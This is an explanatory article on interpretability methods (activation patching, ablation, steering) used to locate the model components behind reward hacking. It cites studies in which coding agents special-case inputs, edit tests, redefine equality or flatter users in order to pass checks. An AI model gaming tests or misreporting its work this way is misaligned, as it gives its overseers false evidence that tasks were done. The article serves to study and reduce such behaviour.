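# Locating the layers and attention heads behind reward hacking by causal intervention

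## Reward hacking and the parts of a model that can be changed

Reward hacking is behaviour in which an AI system scores well on a check while failing the task that the check stands for. Coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, provide clear cases. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives the example of an agent that has to write a function called `is_prime`. The researchers change one of the task's tests so that it requires the function to return False for 7 instead of True. Since 7 is prime, a correct function now fails. An honest agent submits the correct function anyway, or stops and points out the faulty test. A hacking agent passes all the tests by adding a line of code that returns False when the input is 7, which programmers call special-casing.

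Agents also hack on ordinary benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks for agents, *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) reports reward hacks on 1.49% of tasks for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 4.48% for its successor, Opus 5. For OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 1.28% with GPT-5.5 to 12.82% with GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates depend partly on how many loopholes each task leaves open, so they are better evidence of a trend across releases than of any one model's tendency to hack.

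A transcript of a hack shows what the agent did, but not which part of the network produced it. To find out, researchers change the numbers inside the network while it runs and see whether the agent hacks more or less often.

### Proxy reward and true reward

Reward hacking is defined in terms of two scores. The proxy reward is the score the model receives, and the true reward is the score a perfect check of the intended task would give. In the `is_prime` example, the tests supply the proxy reward, and the true reward depends on whether the function is right for every number. The special-cased function gets the full proxy reward but fails the task.

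Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. A proxy is hackable if one policy, meaning a complete rule for how to act, scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. In their example, a robot has to clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the robot earns a point only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, while cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward. If the robot earns a point each for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is not hackable, even though it still omits the kitchen.

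Skalse and colleagues prove that, once policies that act partly at random are included, a proxy avoids every reversal only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. By this standard, almost any practical reward is hackable. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) therefore argues that a definition of hacking should exclude proxies unrelated to the task and set a level of true reward below which the result counts as hacking.

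Experiments on a model's internals require classifying each attempt separately, so researchers apply the same two scores to each one. The hack rate is the share of sampled attempts that an automatic check or a judge classes as reward hacks. Some test environments compute both scores directly. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses one called Countdown-Code for training experiments. It is an arithmetic puzzle in which the model writes both a solution and the tests for it. The proxy reward comes from running the solution against the model's own tests, and the true reward comes from running it against a fixed set. The gap between the two rewards measures the hacking. A model can also hack without any training on the task. In their own cases, Zhong and colleagues regard the agent as treating passing the tests as the thing to maximise, although nobody updates its weights for doing so.

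Reward hacking includes more than tampering with tests. Developers often train language models against a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. People tend to prefer longer answers and answers that agree with them, and the reward model learns both preferences. A language model trained against it can then raise its score by padding its answers or by sycophancy, meaning agreement with the user even where the user is wrong. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, class both as reward hacking because the proxy reward goes up while the quality of the answer stays the same or falls. A long answer is a hack only when the reward model gives points for length that adds nothing. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) tests its method on sycophancy, length bias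 and the gaming of unit tests. These behaviours do not necessarily share a mechanism, and a component that matters for padding may play no part in special-casing.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from those before it. Nearly all current models use an architecture called the transformer. For each token position, the model keeps a vector, often several thousand numbers long, which researchers call the residual stream. At first this vector encodes little more than the token itself. The model's layers update it one after another, and the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token. An activation is any vector that a part of the network computes for a token during this process.

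Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). An attention head moves information from earlier token positions to later ones. For each position, it assigns weights that add up to 1 to that position and all earlier ones, then combines their information in proportion to the weights. The MLP works on each position separately. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), heads mainly route and combine information across positions, while MLPs often transform it or retrieve stored facts. Since only attention moves information between positions, at least one head has to carry the test's expected value to the position where the model writes the special case. An honest agent that reports the faulty test needs the same information, so carrying it does not make a head specific to hacking.

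Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) set out the view of the transformer on which most of this research relies. Every component takes the residual stream as its input and adds its output back to the stream. Nothing overwrites the stream, so at any depth it is a sum:

stream after layer L = token embedding + (attention₁ + MLP₁) + (attention₂ + MLP₂) + … + (attention_L + MLP_L)

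The token embedding is the starting vector. The attention output of a layer is a sum too, with one term for each head. (The equation leaves out normalisation, a rescaling step inside each layer, which for a fixed input mostly amounts to reweighting the terms.)

This structure lets a researcher change one component while the rest of the model runs with its usual weights. Replacing one head's output, a, with another vector, b, changes the stream at that point by exactly b − a. For example, suppose a stream of two numbers starts at (1, 0). In the first layer, head A adds (0, 2) and head B adds (1, 0), so the stream becomes (2, 2). If the researcher sets head A's output to zero, the stream becomes (2, 0). Head B still adds (1, 0) because both heads take their input before either has added anything.

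The MLP in the same layer now receives (2, 0) instead of (2, 2). It applies the same function to a different input, so its output may change, and so may the output of every later component. The effect of an edit on the model's behaviour therefore includes both the edit itself and all the later changes it causes. Earlier layers and earlier token positions have already finished their computation, so they stay the same.

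### Reading an activation and setting it

The simplest way to study activations is to read them with a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property, such as whether the model is hacking, from an activation. The probe does not change how the model runs.

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, built a monitor of this kind for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one version of each model on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions, then trained classifiers to use the residual stream to tell the two versions apart. They applied the monitor to further versions trained on mixtures of the two kinds of data, and compared its results with GPT-4o's judgement of the finished answers. The monitor's F1 scores were between 0.76 and 0.96 on the versions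 trained on hacking examples, where a score of 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms.

A result like this shows that the residual stream contains information related to hacking, but not that the model uses that information to hack. The classifiers learned to separate two fine-tuned versions of a model and could have relied on any difference between them, such as style or answer length.

An intervention tests the use of the information. The researcher sets an activation to a value of their own choosing, lets the model continue from there, and compares the outcome with an ordinary run. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the causal effect of a component as a difference:

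effect = F(activation set to the new value) − F(activation left as it was)

F is the quantity the researcher measures, such as the model's score for a particular next token or the hack rate over many attempts. Unlike a probe, an intervention lets the researcher compare F with and without a change. Because the researcher chooses the change and holds the input and weights fixed, a systematic difference in F must come from the change.

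The same vector can be used both to probe a model and to intervene on it. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) gave the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B coding tasks with contradictory tests. They computed a direction, a vector that stands for a concept, by contrasting the model's activations on reasoning sentences that headed towards a hack with those on sentences that declined one. Projecting a token's activation onto this direction gives a number that tends to be higher when the reasoning concerns a hack, so the direction can be used as a probe. To intervene, the researchers capped this number while the model generated its reasoning, subtracting any excess, and the hack rate fell.

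The direction has an effect, but what it represents is less certain. Sentences that decline a hack often come just before the model submits its work. Meek and colleagues found that steering the model away from hacking along their direction also pushed it partly towards finishing the task. Some of the drop in hacking could therefore come from the model being more likely to stop.

Most of the research on reward hacking uses one or more of three interventions: activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another; ablation, which removes a component's contribution; and steering, which adds or limits a direction during generation.

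### Strength and site

Researchers must choose the strength and site of an intervention before they can determine which component produces a reward hack, and any finding about a component is specific to that strength and site. Strength is how far the new activation lies from the one the model would have computed. Halving a head's output is a weaker intervention than removing it, and either may leave the hack rate unchanged when a larger edit would change it. The site is the layer, the component (a head, an MLP or the whole residual stream) and the token position at which the researcher intervenes.

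A model with 60 layers and 40 heads per layer has 2,400 heads, and a researcher can intervene on each of them at any token. Zhang and colleagues point out that the compute needed to test components one by one grows in proportion to their number. Researchers therefore often choose candidates first with a method that needs less compute. Meek and colleagues, for example, fitted probes at 16 layers, picked layer 35 because its probe best separated hacking from declining, and intervened there. This is a sensible way to find a site that works, but it doesn't rank layers by their causal effect, because the layer where a probe best detects a property may not be the one where an intervention best changes it.

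Most methods for tracing a computation explain why the model produced one specific token, and Barez and colleagues note that behaviour spread over many tokens remains hard to trace. This makes reward hacking by agents difficult to study. The coding attempts that Meek and colleagues collected ran to roughly 80,000 tokens each, and the model may consider a hack, reject it and return to it several times before it edits a file. A token position that suits one model may also be a poor choice for another, since Wilhelm and colleagues found that the hacking signal was strongest early in a Llama model's reasoning but late in a Qwen model's.

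### ImpossibleBench and School of Reward Hacks

To measure the effect of an intervention, researchers need tasks on which they can recognise a hack reliably. Two testbeds recur in this research.

ImpossibleBench modifies solvable tasks from two existing coding benchmarks so that an agent can pass them only by cheating. It uses 103 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a collection of self-contained programming problems, and 349 from SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in large software projects. Each task has two impossible variants. The "one-off" variant changes the expected result of a single test, as in the `is_prime` example. The "conflicting" variant adds a second copy of a test with a different expected result, so the same input must produce two different outputs. The agent is instructed not to modify the tests and to stop if they contradict the specification. Any pass therefore counts as a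 hack, and the hack rate equals the pass rate.

Rates of cheating vary widely with the setting. Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, changing the wording of the prompt cut its rate from 92% to 1%. Agents also cheated in different ways. They edited the tests, special-cased inputs, redefined equality so that every comparison succeeded, or kept a hidden count of calls so that the same input gave different results. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited tests (more than 79% of their hacks), whereas GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods. An intervention that stops one model from editing tests may therefore do little against a model that cheats mainly in other ways.

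Pairing impossible tasks with their solvable originals is especially useful for work on components. An edit that damages the model's ability to program will also lower the hack rate, because special-casing takes some skill, but the model will then solve fewer of the original tasks too. In tests by Meek and colleagues, Qwen3.5-27B without intervention hacked in 27% of its attempts at impossible tasks, submitted honest work in 60%, and did neither in the rest. It solved 75% of the originals. A successful intervention should replace hacks with honest submissions and keep the share of originals solved at about 75%.

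School of Reward Hacks (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) is a dataset of 1,073 short tasks, of which only 100 involve code. Each prompt states a scoring method that is easy to exploit. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) describes one task that asks for a thank-you note and scores it by counting phrases such as "grateful". A note that just repeats these phrases scores well but is useless. Researchers use the dataset to test models and to train models that hack; Wilhelm and colleagues took their hacking examples from it. No automatic check distinguishes a hack from an honest answer in the writing tasks, so another language model usually has to judge, and its errors affect the measured hack rate.

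Results on one testbed do not always carry over to the other. Khursheed and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to follow written rules that included a ban on gaming evaluations. The trained models hacked less often than the original on School of Reward Hacks, but about as often on the impossible SWE-bench tasks.

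## Activation patching: swapping activations between an honest and a hacking run

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with the activation from the same site in another run. If a model answers honestly on one prompt and hacks on a similar one, a researcher can copy one attention head's output from the honest run into the hacking run and measure how far the model moves towards the honest answer. Because the two prompts share most of their content, the swap mainly changes what differs between them. Setting the head's output to zero, a form of ablation, would also remove information that both runs need, such as which programming language to write. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) therefore recommends patching over ablation in most situations.

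### The procedure

In the `is_prime` example, the original task has a test that expects True for 7, and the impossible version has a test that expects False. To make the outcome a single token, a researcher could end both prompts with the same unfinished line of code, `if n == 7: return`. Suppose the model continues with True on the original task and with False on the impossible one. The researcher then works through these steps:

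1. Run the model on the original task and save the activations at every site of interest.
2. Run it on the impossible version and record the output.
3. Run the impossible version again. When the computation reaches the chosen site, such as head 12 in layer 20, overwrite its activation with the saved one and let the later layers continue as usual.
4. Measure how far the output has moved towards the honest run's output.
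5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the other heads and layers.

The result is a grid with one value for each layer and head. The usual measure is the logit difference. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a candidate token before it converts the scores into probabilities. Here the logit difference (LD) is the logit of True minus the logit of False, so a positive value favours the honest token. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, normalise the change by the gap between the two unpatched runs:

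recovery = (LD after patching − LD in the hacking run) / (LD in the honest run − LD in the hacking run)

As an invented example, suppose the logit difference is +2 in the honest run, −3 in the hacking run and +0.5 after patching. The recovery is then (0.5 + 3) / (2 + 3) = 0.7. A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a recovery of 1 means it fully restored the honest run's preference. Recovery is negative when a patch pushes the model further towards the hack.

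A patch can recover part of the logit difference without changing what the model writes. At a recovery of 0.7, the difference is positive, so a model that always picks the highest-scoring token now writes True. A recovery of 0.5 would leave the difference at −0.5, and the model would still write False.

### Choosing which run to patch

The researcher can also copy activations from the hacking run into the honest one, which can pick out different heads. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why with two small circuits, which apply to reward hacking as follows.

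Suppose the model hacks only when head A carries the test's wrong value and head B carries a signal that passing the tests matters most. Copying the honest activation into either head during the hacking run stops the hack. Copying only head A's hacking activation into the honest run doesn't cause a hack, because head B still has its honest activation.

Now suppose heads A and B both carry the wrong value, and either one is enough to make the model hack. Copying an honest activation into head A alone doesn't stop the hack, because head B still supplies the wrong value. Copying a hacking activation into either head of the honest run produces the hack.

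| The model hacks when | Honest activation copied into one head of the hacking run | Hacking activation copied into one head of the honest run |
|---|---|---|
| both heads carry the hacking signal | the hack stops | no change |
| at least one head carries it | no change | the hack appears |

Copying honest activations into the hacking run tests whether a head is necessary for the hack, and copying hacking activations into the honest run tests whether it is sufficient. Patching in only one direction can miss every head in a circuit. Redundant heads are common, partly because of self-repair, in which later heads compensate for one that has changed.

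Heimersheim and Nanda call copying activations from a clean run into a corrupted one "denoising", and the reverse "noising". The clean run is the one that shows the behaviour under study, which is the hacking run in a study of hacking and the honest run in a study of correct answers. Copying activations from the honest run into the hacking run is therefore noising in the first study and denoising in the second.

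A component late in the network can appear sufficient even when it depends on earlier ones. Heimersheim and Nanda give the invented example of a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. Restoring the neuron's output brings back "Prize" without patching the head, because that output already includes the head's contribution. Similarly, if patching a late head stops a hack, that head may only carry the result of computations in earlier layers.

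### How the contrast and the metric affect the result

Zhang and Nanda measured how much the findings depend on how researchers build the second prompt. They had GPT-2 small complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary", a task for which earlier researchers had mapped the relevant heads in that model. One way to build the contrasting prompt is to add random noise to the vector for the second "John". Another is to replace that word with "Mary", which gives an ordinary sentence with a different answer.

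Noise and word replacement led to different sets of heads. In the original sentences, the heads that copy the answer gave 58% of their attention to the correct name. Under noise they gave the two names 26% and 21%, so the noise had disrupted how they work. After a replacement they worked as before, with the names exchanged. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend replacing words with similar ones of the same token length. Changing a test's expected value from True to False is one such replacement.

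The results also depend on which words differ between the two prompts. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John", patching missed most of the three main heads that copy the answer, but when they changed the two names at the start of the sentence, almost every variant of the method found all three. Patching measures the difference between two particular prompts, so it misses components that respond to both in the same way.

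Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring patching effects with the logit difference rather than the probability of the right answer. GPT-2 small has two heads that push against the right answer. In the run with the replaced word, the right answer's probability was already down to 0.03, so a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03, and the probability metric showed only one of the two heads, while the logit difference showed both. The logit difference remains a standard choice for patching heads, and *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) uses it for a model that handles both images and text.

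When the logit difference is used to study reward hacking, much of an apparent recovery of honesty could be damage to the model. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch that simply damages the model makes its predictions more uniform, which pulls a strongly negative logit difference towards zero. In the invented example above, a patch that left the model with no preference between True and False would score (0 + 3) / 5 = 0.6. Looking at the two logits separately helps, since a useful patch should raise the logit of True as well as lower that of False.

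A pass-or-fail measure such as the hack rate has a different problem. Many components usually contribute a little, but such a measure attributes the whole effect to whichever one pushes the model past the threshold. Heimersheim and Nanda consider such measures better suited to confirming a finished hypothesis than to searching for candidates.

### Path patching

An ordinary patch affects every later component that reads the changed residual stream. In path patching, the researcher changes a head's output only in the input to one chosen component, and every other component gets its original input.

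Blocking the path between two heads separates circuits that look the same under ordinary patching. Suppose patching head A reduces hacking. A may act only through a later head B, or it may act on the output directly while B amplifies its effect. If blocking the path from A to B removes the whole effect, A works through B. If some effect remains, A also has another route to the output.

Zhang and Nanda's replication shows why the extra work can be necessary. Patching one head at a time recovered only part of the GPT-2 circuit that the earlier researchers had mapped with path patching and much manual inspection, although every head it flagged belonged to that circuit. Under noise, one of these heads looked harmful although it helps. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with large sites, such as the whole residual stream at a layer, then moving to single heads, and using path patching last.

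### Attribution patching and the MIB benchmark

Exact patching needs a separate run for every site, so a model with 2,400 heads needs 2,400 runs for each pair of prompts. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from a gradient, which measures how fast the metric changes when an activation changes slightly:

estimated effect = (activation in the honest run − activation in the hacking run) · gradient of the metric in the hacking run

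The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. The researcher gets the activations from one run on each prompt, and the gradients for every head from a single backward pass through the hacking run.

The gradient estimate assumes that the metric changes at a constant rate between the two activations. For example, suppose (with invented numbers) that a head outputs a single number, 0 in the hacking run and 2 in the honest run, and that the gradient at 0 is 1.5. The estimated effect is 2 × 1.5 = 3. If the first unit of change adds 1.5 but the second adds only 0.5, exact patching gives 2. Large errors are most likely where the two activations are far apart or where the model's response levels off.

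Nanda's *Attribution Patching* (2023) recommends the method for exploratory work but does not present it as perfectly reliable. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual workflow as screening all components with attribution patching, then testing the most promising ones with exact patching.

There is now some systematic evidence that the screening works. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, which are sets of components and connections that carry out a task. To score a circuit, they replace the activations outside it with those from a contrasting prompt and measure how much of the model's logit difference survives:

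faithfulness = (metric with the circuit alone − metric with everything ablated) / (metric of the full model − metric with everything ablated)

They compute this at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections, and summarise the resulting curve with two scores. The first favours methods that find components that improve performance on the task. The second favours methods that match the full model, including by finding components that work against the task. The second score is more relevant to hacking, because a complete explanation has to include any heads that suppress the hack.

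Methods based on attribution and methods that use optimisation to learn which connections to keep did best at locating circuits. This is good support for using attribution patching as a first step, but the behaviour tested was much simpler than hacking by an agent. The tasks were choosing a name, adding or subtracting numbers of up to two digits, and answering multiple-choice questions, and the largest model had 8 billion parameters.

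### Attribution without intervention: reward-lens

"Attribution" also refers to a method that uses no interventions or gradients. The final residual stream is a sum of component outputs, so a researcher can calculate how much each component adds directly to the model's output. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) tested whether these direct contributions predict the effects of patching in reward models, which often supply the proxy reward in training.

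A reward model reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number, which it computes from the final stream vector h:

reward = w · h + b

Here w is a fixed vector and b a constant. Because h is a sum over components, the reward splits exactly into one contribution per component. Nadaf calculated the contributions of 64 components (the attention block and the MLP in each of 32 layers) in two models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and ArmoRM-Llama3-8B. He then patched each component between a preferred and a rejected answer, and compared the ranking of components by patching effect with their ranking by contribution. The average Spearman correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM.

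These averages come from only three pairs of answers per model, with individual values between −0.445 and +0.125, so they do not establish that the relation is negative. In all six cases, though, direct contribution was a poor guide to causal effect. On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the MLPs in the last three layers made the largest contributions (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91), yet patching late MLPs had almost no effect. The largest patching effect, 30.31, came from the MLP in the first layer.

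That number also raises doubts about the patching. The average reward gap between preferred and rejected helpfulness answers was 6.4, and the patch moved the reward by nearly five times that. The two answers in a pair are worded differently throughout, and the first MLP processes little besides the words themselves, so swapping its output probably disrupted the model's representation of the text. Zhang and Nanda note that the first MLP in GPT-2 strongly affects the output whatever the task. Some of the disagreement between the rankings may therefore come from pairs that are too dissimilar for patching.

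Patching all 64 components took about 30 minutes for a single pair, compared with 10 seconds for the direct contributions. Nadaf advises using the contributions only for exploration and patching before making a causal claim.

### Pairing an original task with its impossible version

ImpossibleBench provides prompt pairs, because every impossible task has a solvable original. In the one-off variant, the two prompts align token by token if the new expected value has as many tokens as the old one. In the conflicting variant, the extra test shifts every token after it.

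However, this pair does not isolate the decision to hack. The two tasks differ in the value the test expects, so patching will pick out heads that carry this value or compare it with the specification, and an honest agent needs those heads too. The model also has no reason to hack on the original task, since a correct function passes.

To better isolate the decision to hack, a researcher can use the impossible task in both runs and change only the instructions. Rewording the prompt nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on some conflicting tasks. A similar pair of prompts for an open-weight model, whose activations researchers can access, would contrast hacking with restraint on the same faulty test. Patching between these runs would also pick out heads that merely process the changed wording, so the comparison needs several wordings.

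A third option is to sample many attempts from one prompt and pair an attempt that hacks with one that does not. The two runs have identical activations up to the first token that differs, so patching there has no effect. The useful sites come later, in text the model has written itself. A patch at these sites may carry over the content of an honest sentence along with whatever led the model to write it.

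*The Point of No Return* (2026) studies deception with pairs of this third type, each containing one honest and one deceptive continuation. It ranks heads by attribution patching and sums each head's score over the whole sentence in which the model commits to deceiving, because the method that finds this sentence does not identify a single decisive token.

### Unequal lengths, long attempts and no single answer token

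Patching requires a donor activation for each position, but honest and hacking runs rarely have the same length. *The Point of No Return* extends a short honest continuation with more honest sentences until it has enough tokens, then copies the activations in order, starting with the first token to the first position. This fills every position, but the paired tokens may be unrelated.

Matching positions by their role in the prompt is safer where the prompts have a regular structure. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, gave models short patterns to complete and copied activations from prompts with ten examples into prompts with one example or none. Each activation was copied to the position with the same role, such as the one where the model predicts the answer. With no examples, patching 16 of the 208 heads in Gemma 2-2B raised accuracy on one pattern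 from 1% to 56%, while patching random heads outside the circuit left it below 1%. Wessel interprets the patches as extra input to a pathway the model already had. Coding tasks also have recurring parts, such as the test's expected value and the end of the instructions, which could serve as matching positions.

A harder problem is that a hack has no single answer token. It can be an edited test file or a class that redefines equality, and the model can write either in many ways. Even detectors usually combine information from many tokens. For example, *hacktrace* (2026), which detects hacks in generated code, applies its trained classifiers to up to 600 tokens of the model's final turn. One way around this is to ask the model a question about a finished solution. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) does this to read activations at the last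 token of a fixed prompt. The same format would suit patching, but it would locate the components that matter for assessing a hack, which may differ from those that matter for writing one.

The more direct solution is to patch activations at the prompt tokens, let the model write its whole answer, and check the result. Senthil Kumar (2026) did this with Qwen3 models in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, using checkable instructions such as a ban on commas. The models followed some of these instructions only when they reasoned first, and others only when they did not. Each patch copied the output of one layer's attention block or MLP from the successful run to the failing one, matching token positions by index. An automatic checker then scored the new answer.

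For instructions about exact form, 52% of the failures could be fixed by at least one patch, compared with 31% for instructions that require planning. Among these fixable failures, about 77% of all patches worked, and no layer or type of component stood out, so the experiment provides little evidence about location. These failures may have been borderline cases that almost any disturbance would fix. Patching in activations from an unrelated prompt would test that explanation.

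Activation patching on ImpossibleBench would measure the hack rate, along with the share of honest submissions to detect patches that merely damage the model's coding. The compute required is an obstacle. Testing 2,400 heads with 20 attempts each would take 48,000 attempts, or almost 4 billion tokens at the 80,000 tokens per attempt that Meek and colleagues observed. Matching positions between runs is also difficult, because an agent reacts to the output of its own commands, so two attempts soon contain different files and error messages. Few positions can be matched after the first turns.

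### Head-level evidence on reward hacking and related behaviour

Little, if any, published work patches individual heads between honest and hacking runs. Experiments on hacking itself have mostly intervened on directions in the residual stream. Meek and colleagues capped a direction at one layer, and Beigi and colleagues chose a single layer for each of their directions. Neither experiment identifies a head, and the available head-level evidence comes from related behaviour.

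One such behaviour is sycophancy. In *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024), Chen and colleagues identified the components, less than 5% of the total, that most affect whether a model gives up a correct answer after the user objects. They fine-tuned only those, a method they named pinpoint tuning. Its success shows that changing these components is enough to reduce sycophancy, but training a different set might have worked too, so sycophancy may not depend on them alone.

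Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random or incorrect rewards improves its results on some mathematics benchmarks. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gain to memorised answers. Yan and colleagues copied activations from the trained model into the original one. Patching MLPs recovered much more of the accuracy gain than patching attention heads, so a search restricted to heads would have missed most of the effect. Llama-3.1-8B, which had not memorised the answers, showed no comparable recovery.

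Yan and colleagues identify layers 18 to 20 as where the model retrieves a memorised answer. The patching results alone do not support such a narrow range, since recovery was high from the early layers onwards and fell only at layer 21. Yan and colleagues also based their choice on separate measurements of how the MLPs affect the model's predictions.

### The head experiments in "The Thinking Leakage"

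*The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful template for a study of hacking heads, although it addresses a different question. Zhu and colleagues studied Qwen3 models, which can either reason at length before answering or answer directly. In direct mode, the prompt ends with an empty reasoning block of four tokens. Reinforcement learning in direct mode raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on competition mathematics from 0.17 to 0.43. Zhu and colleagues suspected that the model was mostly returning to its reasoning mode.

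Information from the empty block can reach the answer only through attention, so they suspected the heads that attend to the block most. They ranked the original model's heads by their attention to the block, then prevented the top 5% from attending to it. On a scale where 0 is the model's usual state in direct mode and 1 is its state in reasoning mode, this moved the 8-billion-parameter model to 0.78. Doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen heads moved it to only 0.03 on average, so the effect depends on which heads are blocked.

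Zhu and colleagues then ran the original and trained models on the same text and copied the output of one head at a time from the trained model into the original. Using identical text avoids the problem of unequal lengths. In the 8-billion-parameter model, copying one head in layer 18 reproduced 44% of the shift that training had caused. They had ranked the heads on 30 texts, and when they repeated the measurement on 60 others, the figure was again 44%. In all three model sizes, the three heads with the largest effects were among the 5% that attended most to the empty block.

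The individual effects of all the patched heads add up to 250% of the shift in the 8-billion-parameter model and −40% in the smallest one, so the 44% is not a share of a fixed total. The result also does not mean that training changed this head's own weights, because in the trained model the head receives altered input from earlier layers. *Weight Patching* (2026) points out that an important activation need not originate in the component that carries it.

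These head experiments measured activations on fixed text, so they do not show how much each head contributes to accuracy. To measure effects on accuracy, Zhu and colleagues swapped eight dimensions of the residual stream between the original and trained models, in nearly every layer, while the models wrote their answers. Giving the trained model the original's values removed 75% of the accuracy gain, and the reverse swap transferred 50% of it. With eight random dimensions, the figures were −3% and 10%.

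Researchers could adapt this design to reward hacking with few changes. A model fine-tuned on School of Reward Hacks and the original model can read the same attempts at a task, so researchers can patch every head at matching positions and compare the leading heads with random ones. They would then need to test the heads that pass this comparison while the model writes its own solutions to ImpossibleBench tasks, measuring the hack rate and the share of original tasks solved.

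## Ablation: removing a head, a layer or a direction

Ablation removes the contribution of one part of a model and lets the rest run as usual. Unlike activation patching, it doesn't need a second run that matches the first token by token. This suits coding agents, whose honest and hacking attempts soon diverge. A researcher can switch off a head for entire attempts and compare how often the agent hacks with and without it.

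To ablate a head, the researcher has to choose a value to replace its output, whereas patching takes that value from the honest run. Different choices can make different heads look important.

### Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation

Researchers mainly use four replacement values:

| Ablation | Replacement for the head's output | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | a vector of zeros | What does the model do if the head adds nothing? |
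| Mean | the head's average output over a set of tasks | What does the model do if the head's output is typical but never depends on the task? |
| Resample | the head's output on another task, drawn at random | What does the model do if the head carries information about a different task? |
| Optimal | the constant that best preserves the model's predictions | How well can the model do without the head's information about the task? |

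Suppose a head outputs a single number, 6 on impossible tasks where the model hacks and 4 on the solvable originals. Zero ablation sets the output to 0. Mean ablation over an equal mix of both kinds of task sets it to 5. Resample ablation sets it to 4 or 6, depending on which task the researcher draws. If the researcher always uses the matching original task, resample ablation is the same as activation patching, which *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) treats as one type of ablation.

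Optimal ablation comes from Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They search for the constant a* that keeps the model's predictions as close as possible to those of the intact model:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(model with the head set to a, intact model)

L measures how much the two sets of predictions differ. Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. Deletion removes the information the head carried about the input. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which may cause later layers to treat the input as a different one or to behave in ways they never did in training. In the example, 0 is an off-distribution activation, because the head never outputs it on either kind of task.

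Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using a task in which the model completes a sentence with the right name. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation. All four methods remove the component's information about the input, so Li and Janson attribute the extra damage from the other three to spoofing. By this measure, most of the damage from zero ablation of a typical component comes from the replacement value.

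The four methods also differ in strength. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place them on a common scale for a pair of matched prompts. A dose of +1 leaves the activation as it is, −1 gives it the value from the partner prompt, and 0 puts it at the midpoint:

dose = (new value − midpoint) / (original value − midpoint)

For a hacking run in the example, the midpoint is 5, so mean ablation has a dose of (5 − 5) / (6 − 5) = 0. Copying in the honest value gives −1, but zero ablation gives (0 − 5) / (6 − 5) = −5. Zeroing this head pushes it far beyond its honest value, so a fall in hacking could be a reaction to an extreme input.

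Mean and optimal ablation have a different weakness when the dataset contains only reward hacking. If the researcher averages over impossible tasks alone, and the model hacks on all of them, the head's mean output is 6, so replacing its output with the mean removes nothing. Optimal ablation fitted on the same tasks would also give 6, because that value leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Both methods need a dataset that includes solvable originals or honest attempts.

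### Removing a head and removing a direction

To remove a head, a researcher has to zero its result before the layer mixes it with the other heads' results. In a typical implementation, the layer places these results side by side and multiplies them by one large matrix, which mixes them before they enter the residual stream.

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that zeroed a slice of the layer's output after the multiplication, which removes a mixture of all the heads. Huang ran this version and the correct one on the 144 heads of GPT-2 small with a simple copying task. The effects measured by the two versions had a correlation of 0.057, and their top five heads did not overlap. The faulty version still produces a plausible ranking, so a researcher could easily miss the mistake.

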